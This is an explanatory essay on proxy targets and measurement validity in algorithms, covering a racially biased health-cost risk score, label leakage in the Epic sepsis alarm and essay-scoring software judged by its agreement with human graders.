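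An accurate cost forecast can rank patients wrongly by how sick they are. Suppose a person with full access to care costs $3,000 a year for each chronic condition, and a person with poor access costs 30% less because they miss appointments and seldom see specialists. Ana and Ben each have four conditions, but Ben has poor access because he lives far from the clinic and cannot take time off work. Carla and Dev each have three, and Dev also has poor access. An accurate forecast would predict $12,000 for Ana, $8,400 for Ben, $9,000 for Carla and $6,300 for Dev, so it would rank Carla above Ben even though Ben has more conditions.

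| Patient | Conditions | Access | Actual cost | Forecast from all the data | Forecast from conditions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | Full | $12,000 | $12,000 | $10,200 |
| Ben | 4 | Poor | $8,400 | $8,400 | $10,200 |
| Carla | 3 | Full | $9,000 | $9,000 | $7,650 |
| Dev | 3 | Poor | $6,300 | $6,300 | $7,650 |

The forecast from all the data, including last year's costs, predicts everyone's costs exactly. If the programme has two places, they go to Ana and Carla, even though Ben is sicker than Carla. Running the software again gives the same result, and so will next year's claims if Ben still cannot get to the clinic. The forecast from conditions alone is the average cost of people with the same number of conditions. It is wrong by at least $1,350 for every patient, but it selects Ana and Ben, who are the sickest.

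Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found the same pattern in a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential records. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics. The other left those out and used 128 inputs on current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

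Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for when to leave an input out. In the simplest, linear case, an input does harm if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the proxy but is unrelated to the real target or falls as the target rises. Past spending fits this description in the example, because Ana's is higher than Ben's but they're equally ill. The rule is hard to apply because developers usually use a proxy when they have no record of the real target.

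### What changing the target did

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome. They used two thirds of their data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
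|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, although the inputs still did not include race. The three models were much more alike on the other measures, so a developer who compared only those would have had little reason to think the choice of target mattered.

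The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed its target to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

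The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy for illness. Milliman, an actuarial firm that develops another risk score, notes that people who struggle to get care may have illnesses that never appear in their claims. A model trained on recorded conditions could therefore still underestimate how sick they are, and the true gap in health may be wider than 4.8 against 3.8. Blood tests are a partial safeguard because they can show undiagnosed illness, but only in people who have been tested.

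In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for spotting a biased target before training a full model. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes. The method can compare only recorded outcomes. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that popular ways of making health algorithms fairer can worsen outcomes for patients of every racial and ethnic group.

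### The defence that cost was the intended target

The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company said the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

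This is correct as a description of the model. But if validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, as the *Standards* define it, the defence covers only one interpretation. It was sound to read the score as a prediction that a patient would probably cost $35,000 the next year. But the hospital was choosing patients by reading a higher score as a sign of greater need, and that interpretation was not sound.

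There were reasons to choose cost as the target. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used scores, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. However, Obermeyer and colleagues argue that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. If so, even a hospital that cared only about savings would have done better to predict avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. It also selected a larger share of Black patients.

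UnitedHealth also called the score "just one of many data elements", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Doctors had the final say over many patients, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted conditions would have made it 26.9%.

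### Five ways a recorded outcome can mislead

The difference between health spending and illness is an example of target variable bias. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this term for systematic differences between the outcome that decision makers care about and the recorded outcome that a model predicts. The paper divides model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose or construct a recorded quantity to represent the real target. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that quantity. Accuracy, AUROC and calibration on held-out data test only the prediction step.

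Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of target variable bias:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the real target | Courts record new arrests, not new crimes |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Tutoring helped a pupil pass, so the records make the pupil look low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision | Courts see whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if they grant bail |
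| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over- or under-represented in the outcome data | Courts denied bail more often to some groups, so a model predicts less well for them |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor chose a treatment after seeing a test result that the model lacks |

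Outcome measurement error can affect any model. The other four sources matter when the decision can change the outcome, as it usually can in medicine, lending and criminal justice. The spending score's main problem was outcome measurement error. Enrolment in the programme could also have changed patients' health, but Obermeyer's team ran checks that ruled out a large effect within the year.

Arrest records have a similar problem to health spending. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022) note that arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that different groups commit at similar rates. A model can therefore predict new arrests accurately but new crimes badly. The error is systematic where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

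One way to look for such problems is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier research. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. In the spending score example, Ben would still not get a place, because the forecast was already perfect.

One suggested check on a proxy is to test the model trained on it against several other plausible outcomes. Good results on all of them are some evidence for the proxy, but the hospital study suggests that this evidence can be weak. The total-cost model did reasonably well at finding both patients with high avoidable costs and patients with many chronic conditions, yet the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group was about half that in the group chosen by the conditions model.

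### Correct death records and the wrong risk

A model can also mislead even when its target is the right kind of quantity and every record is correct. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a 1990s project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia to help doctors decide which patients to admit to hospital. Caruana's neural network had an AUROC of 0.86. A simpler program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

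The doctors knew the likely reason, which was that they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. Suppose that 15% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home, but 5% die after intensive care. Suppose also that 8% of other patients die under ordinary care. The hospital would record death rates of 5% for asthmatic patients and 8% for the others, and a model that predicted those rates would be perfectly calibrated. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would give asthmatic patients lower priority, although they are in more danger without treatment.

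Tal calls this target specification bias. The doctors wanted to know the risk of death if all patients received the same care, but the records showed deaths under the care patients actually received. Most developers evaluate a model by how well its predictions match the recorded outcomes, or labels, and Tal argues that this overstates how accurately it predicts the real target. More careful records would not have fixed the error, because nobody had miscounted the deaths, and neither would more patients from the same hospital, because its doctors would have kept treating asthmatic patients differently. People noticed the error because the simpler program's rule was easy to read and the doctors could explain it.

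Tal's proposed remedy follows the way metrologists treat atomic clocks. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Metrologists therefore estimate how far each clock departs from the ideal and include the uncertainty of that estimate in its stated accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to do the same for the gap between their labels and the real target.

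This principle is sound but much harder to apply in a hospital. Metrologists have good physical theory and can vary the conditions inside a clock, but a hospital cannot withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients to see what happens. It must rely on assumptions about how they would have fared without that care, and Tal accepts that methods for reporting such estimates in machine learning are still at an early stage. Developers also have to decide which hypothetical situation to consider. For an admission decision, the risk if the patient goes home seems more useful than the risk if everyone receives the same care.

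### Why developers keep a target they know is wrong

Developers often know that their target is imperfect. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose targets. The interviewees weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, portability to other settings, and the resources required. Some replaced a target when a model could not predict it well enough. This is practical, but good accuracy figures may then partly reflect the choice of a target that is easy to predict.

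Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten recent papers on tools that use the free text in health records to support clinical decisions. In three of the ten, the target did not match the clinical goal, a failure of construct validity, and in all three the developers had acknowledged the problem:

- One tool was supposed to match patients with lower back pain to the best treatment. Its data showed only which treatment each patient had been referred to, with no follow-up on whether it worked.
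- Another was supposed to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists according to a hospital's official criteria. The developers trained it on past decisions that did not always follow those criteria, because relabelling the records would have taken too long.
- The third was supposed to improve the detection of depression in cancer patients, which doctors often miss. In its training data, patients whose depression the doctors had missed counted as not depressed.

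The developers carried on because the tools could still serve other goals, such as saving staff time, comparing data sources or producing a publishable result. Kernahan and colleagues found that the abstracts of the three papers obscured the problem, even though the full texts discussed it. The back pain paper's abstract, for example, referred to "suggesting optimal treatments". A hospital manager who read only the abstract would expect the tool to recommend the best treatment, but it predicts what doctors already do.

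Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that ten papers on one type of tool cannot show how common such targets are. They also had no access to the underlying datasets and relied on what the developers disclosed, so they say only that they observed no problem with the target in the other seven papers.

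## A hospital sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Like the depression tool, a widely used hospital sepsis alarm had a target that depended on what doctors had noticed. Its inputs included drugs and tests they had already ordered.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and no single test is enough to diagnose it. Doctors who suspect sepsis usually order a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a lactate test, because lactate tends to rise when organs get too little oxygen. They treat sepsis with antibiotics and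 fluids.

Many American hospitals keep their records in software made by Epic Systems, which covers 54% of US patients, according to *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024). In the late 2010s the company began to offer the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches it.

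The first version was a logistic regression, a fixed formula:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x values come from the patient's record, and the w values are weights that Epic set in advance. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The same chart always gave the same score, so the model's test-retest reliability was perfect.

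Epic fitted the weights to data from three health systems. It told customers to expect an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan physician who helped to test the model, explained Epic's target in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. The definition of onset also tied the target to the doctors' behaviour, so the model predicted sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians", in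 Singh's words. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the dispute was about how to define sepsis and when it begins.

### Missed cases and false alarms at Michigan

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the model's AUROC was 0.63. Jercich quotes them in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* as concluding that calibration was also poor, so staff could not read a score of 20 as a 20% risk.

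The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have needed to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2021) reports that they would have needed 109 assessments per case if they responded every time the score was above 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours.

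An alert is most useful when the doctors have not already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, so only one in 38 was such a case.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would likely produce more false alarms, Healthcare Innovation reported. The objection applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the 67% missed at the one the researchers used. Epic makes a better argument in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, which tells hospitals that predictive models need local analysis and tuning. A model with weights fitted to three health systems may not suit a fourth.

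Later results support that point. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other conditions. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at two others.

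Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The whole interval lies below the range Epic had reported. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, so they are not fully independent, but leaving one out would hardly change the result. The pooled figure may overstate the model's performance, because it includes scores that the model produced after doctors had started to act.

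### What the scores were worth before doctors acted

Early evidence suggested that the alerts came late. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, tested the model at five Colorado hospitals in 2017 and found an AUROC of 0.73. The score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test. The model did not run in the emergency departments there, which may explain some of the delay. Becker's Hospital Review quotes another group of researchers as concluding that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis".

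Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found something similar in Houston (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, 2024). Of 5,433 emergency patients who developed sepsis, 3,180 had no alert. Half of the other 2,253 had their alert only after the sepsis had begun.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on such late scores. They took the scores the software recorded during 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. For each hospitalization, they kept the highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. The alert threshold was again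 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it is a poor measure of how well the alarm predicts sepsis. Most researchers count only the scores from before a patient meets the formal criteria, which here gives 0.62. But in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had already ordered at least one of the tests or treatments by then. Excluding the scores that followed such orders lowered the AUROC to 0.47, about the same as guessing. At that stage, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert gave doctors no useful information.

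Kamran and colleagues describe this as label leakage, which happens when the inputs contain traces of the outcome that would not yet be there when a prediction could help. Suppose an alarm's only rule is to flag anyone with an order for a blood culture. Of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis, and doctors order cultures for 45 of them and for 95 of the other 950. The rule flags 90% of the sepsis patients and 10% of the rest, which gives it an AUROC of 0.90. Before the doctors place their orders, every patient has the same score and the AUROC is 0.50. The alarm is useless despite its accuracy because whoever ordered the culture already suspected an infection.

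Epic's model used many other inputs, but the results for individual orders fit this explanation. When Kamran and colleagues kept only the scores from before the blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53. When they kept only those from before the order for fluids, it was 0.61, almost as high as with no restriction. Doctors may order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, while they give fluids for many reasons.

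### Whether the early scores simply had less data

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may also have occurred because scores calculated earlier in the stay use less data. At the first sign of treatment, the records of sepsis patients contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Any model might do worse with so little data, even one whose scores didn't depend on what doctors did.

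To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, but no orders. Moving the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment lowered the baseline model's AUROC by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, and lowered the AUROC of Epic's model by 0.15.

If the baseline's performance fell only because it had to predict earlier, then earlier prediction accounts for roughly three fifths of the fall in Epic's model, and reliance on doctors' orders accounts for the rest. This division is approximate because nurses may check a patient more often when they are worried, so the baseline could also reflect some clinical suspicion. In another analysis, the researchers compared patients with similar numbers of orders. At every level, Epic's model did worse when predicting before treatment than before the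 criteria for sepsis were met, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose.

The researchers concluded that both causes probably contributed, so the university's headline about "cribbing" gives only part of the explanation. The cause made no difference to a doctor at Michigan, because the alarm could not pick out sepsis patients before someone had begun to test or treat them.

### The second version at four health systems

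Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single formula with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also changed the target from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own patients. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organizations still had the old one.

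*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had just switched to the updated model. All four had retrained it locally. The researchers repeated the check for leakage by dropping scores that came after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For each health system, they also found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and counted how many patients at or above it had sepsis.

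| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before doctors acted | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 72% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
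| MetroHealth, Ohio | 60% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The redesign fixed the worst fault. Excluding the late scores lowered the new model's AUROC by at most 0.03 at any of the four systems, and for the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted. The old version was still running silently on the same patients. Its AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria was 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model did better at all four systems. The high end of the old model's range also shows how much its results depended on the hospital and on how researchers defined sepsis.

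The score threshold did not carry over between hospitals, a problem that AUROC does not detect. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluating the new version. At Michigan, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. At Emory, it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than a threshold of 37.

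Even within one health system, a single threshold may not suit everyone. Dutta and colleagues found that the score that best balanced missed cases against false alarms at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

False alarms remained common at the four systems, where between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. A higher AUROC did not always mean a smaller share of false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, where sepsis was about three times as common.

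The new model also needs a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the count is not back yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The AUROC therefore omits patients whom emergency department doctors still have to treat.

The least visible problem is the definition of a case. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone has taken a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed, and who therefore got neither, counts as free of sepsis. If the alarm correctly flagged that patient, the study would record a false alarm. The new version may well warn doctors a few hours early about cases they would find anyway, but this kind of study cannot show whether it finds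 cases they would miss.

Live alerts can also affect which patients meet the definition of sepsis, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help to confirm the case. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, but they found no change in sepsis rates after the switch. Silent tests are better evidence against it. When Dutta and colleagues ran the model without showing staff the scores, the AUROC was 0.89, within the range at the four systems with live alerts.

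### Counting by patient and counting by prediction

The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Many researchers judge the software by one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began. Others treat every score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed within a fixed number of hours.

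Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold for most of Monday, drops below it on Tuesday and rises above it again on Wednesday, three hours before sepsis begins. The alarm has one success if we count by patient. If we instead count each prediction and require sepsis to begin within eight hours, Wednesday's alerts are right, but all of Monday's, which the nurses also had to answer, are false.

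Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalizations at three Massachusetts hospitals, using the second version without local retraining. Counting by prediction instead of by patient lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts for every true one from about six to 24.

They argue that counting by patient makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, this method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms, but for everyone else it used the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm.

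Many hospitals mute the alarm for some hours after an alert to spare their staff repeated interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53. They think that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis triggered the muting, which then blocked alerts that would have come at the right time.

Other researchers found a much smaller gap between the two methods. Wong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within eight, both counting by prediction. Both used locally trained models, which probably explains part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis begins early in the stay, when the model also gives more high scores, but comparisons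 within a single hour do not capture that pattern. Their 0.62 is therefore a stricter measure than the others, and it does not show that the model fails everywhere.

A hospital should choose its count based on what its staff do with an alert. If a nurse has to assess the patient each time, the count by prediction is closer to the real workload. In the four-system study, finding one case of sepsis that would begin within four hours took 24 to 69 assessments. For alerts that only put the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the number was between four and eight.

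### One set of scores and three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also compared the same scores, from 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, with three standard definitions of sepsis. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, requires signs of inflammation together with failing organs. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment and failing organs. Sepsis-3, on which they had trained the model, has a looser test for infection than the CDC's. The last two columns of the table use a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

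| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully report either 0.94 or 0.85 for the same scores, depending on the definition of sepsis. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis under Sepsis-3, mainly because more patients met that definition. None of the three definitions is a reference standard the way arterial blood is for an oximeter. Each was designed for a different purpose, and they differ on who has sepsis and when it began.

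The AUROC depends on the mix of patients as much as on the definition of sepsis. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below seriously ill patients, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

Calibration was weak under all three definitions. Even for Sepsis-3, the score, read as a percentage, differed from the observed frequency by about 5 percentage points on average. That is a large gap given that only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis.

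The study's check for leakage gave a mixed result. Dropping the scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, and the paper's discussion reports no significant loss of performance before doctors recognized sepsis. But when the researchers dropped the scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A separate measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the remaining patients were sicker and harder to rank. If so, leakage may not have caused the fall, but it is still possible because the new model's inputs include the medications and procedures a patient has received. Wong and colleagues saw no comparable fall at their four systems, where the AUROC before a lactate order was 0.81 to 0.90.

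### Deaths and time to treatment

Good predictions save lives only if staff act on them in time, and there is little evidence that they save lives in practice. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model. Cull and colleagues (2023) compared patients at one centre before and after it introduced alerts based on the model's first version. Among patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower.

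This kind of comparison can mislead because the researchers used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and a campaign against sepsis makes staff look harder for it. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and 24 deaths in one year. The next year it records the same numbers plus 50 mild cases that nobody would have noticed before, and all 50 of those patients survive. Mortality falls from 24% to 16%, although the hospital has saved no more lives. Dutta and colleagues warn of this bias, and Cull and colleagues describe their result as a hypothesis that needs a more rigorous study.

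Healthcare Innovation also mentions an analysis of 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality, but this link does not establish that the alerts caused the reduction. Burgin and colleagues, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that patients did not get antibiotics sooner with the first version. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested whether warnings to emergency clinicians and pharmacists could speed up treatment, using a randomized design, which gives much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Wong and colleagues state that their study of the second version was not designed to measure any effect on deaths.

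## Essay-scoring software that agreed with human graders

Epic trained its first sepsis model on cases that hospitals had recognised and billed for. Developers of essay-scoring software similarly train it on marks from human graders, and usually judge it by how closely its scores match other human marks. The scores have long matched well, but critics argue that the software measures features that accompany good writing rather than the quality of the writing itself.

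The American researcher Ellis Page built the first such program in the 1960s. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) reports that it measured 32 features of 276 high school essays and reached a correlation of 0.65 with human scores. Page accepted that a computer could not judge a student's choice of words directly. As a proxy, the program counted words that were not on a list of common ones, because Page expected students with better diction to use more rare words.

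In 2012, a University of Akron press release reported "virtually identical levels of accuracy" for essay-scoring software and human graders. Les Perelman of MIT, a critic of automated scoring, quotes the release and disputes the claim (Perelman, 2024).

### How e-rater turns a text into a score

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. It has used its own program, e-rater, to score essays since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that scores essays on ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure organization and development, and two measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same question that received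 high or low marks.

The program converts each feature to a standardized value z, which is the number of standard deviations by which the essay lies above or below the average. It then adds up the values with weights:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Developers usually find the weight of each feature by regression on essays that humans have already scored. They rescale the machine's scores to have the same average and spread as a human grader's. In the models that Attali and Burstein tested, organization and development generally had the largest weights, while the two features that compare vocabulary together had 15% of the weight.

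Attali and Burstein tried to make the features independent of length, but some still favor longer essays. They add one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, so an essay with no grammatical errors has an error rate of 1/250 if it is 250 words long and 1/1,000 if it is 1,000 words long. According to Perelman, the organization and development features essentially measure the number of parts in an essay and the average length of a part. Multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the essay.

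None of the ten features depends on whether the facts are right or the argument is logical. In a 2023 review, Barkaoui and Woodworth conclude that scoring programs cannot measure the quality of an argument. In one system based on e-rater, content explained only 1 to 6% of the variance in scores.

### Approval by agreement

Cohen's kappa is a poor fit for essay marks because it treats a 5 and a 4 as no closer than a 5 and a 1. Testers therefore use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

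QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose a human gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the machine gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. To get the chance figure, we pair every human score with every machine score, regardless of essay. The 16 squared differences average 1.5, so QWK is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67. If the machine had given the first essay a 5 instead of a 3, it would still have matched the human exactly on two essays, but QWK would have been −0.25.

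Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, a collection of ETS studies, give the guidelines that ETS used to evaluate e-rater for the GRE:

- QWK and the correlation with a human score should both be at least 0.70.
- Neither should be more than 0.10 below the figure for two humans.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.
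- Within any group of test takers that ETS wants to check, the gap should be no more than 0.10 standard deviations.

The guidelines also called for comparing scores with outside evidence, such as grades in English classes. This is stricter than checking only for agreement with human graders, which Foltz (2012) describes as the most common benchmark for scoring programs.

On the GRE essay that asks for an opinion on an issue, two human graders' scores had a correlation of 0.74 with each other. Scores from a version of the e-rater program without the two features for topic vocabulary had a correlation of 0.79 with those of one of the same graders. A machine can agree with a human grader more closely than a second human does because its scores have no random variation between graders.

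The ETS researchers inferred that human graders had not given much weight to content either. The result does not establish this, because the features the researchers left out only compare vocabulary. A grader could care a great deal about the quality of an argument without rewarding particular words. But if the graders did pay little attention to content, a program fitted to their scores would have the same fault, and comparing its scores with theirs would not reveal it.

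### What a word count can achieve

Attali and Burstein concede the main weakness of judging scoring software by its agreement with human graders. They say that a program that considers only an essay's length can agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other, even though such a system is clearly "not valid."

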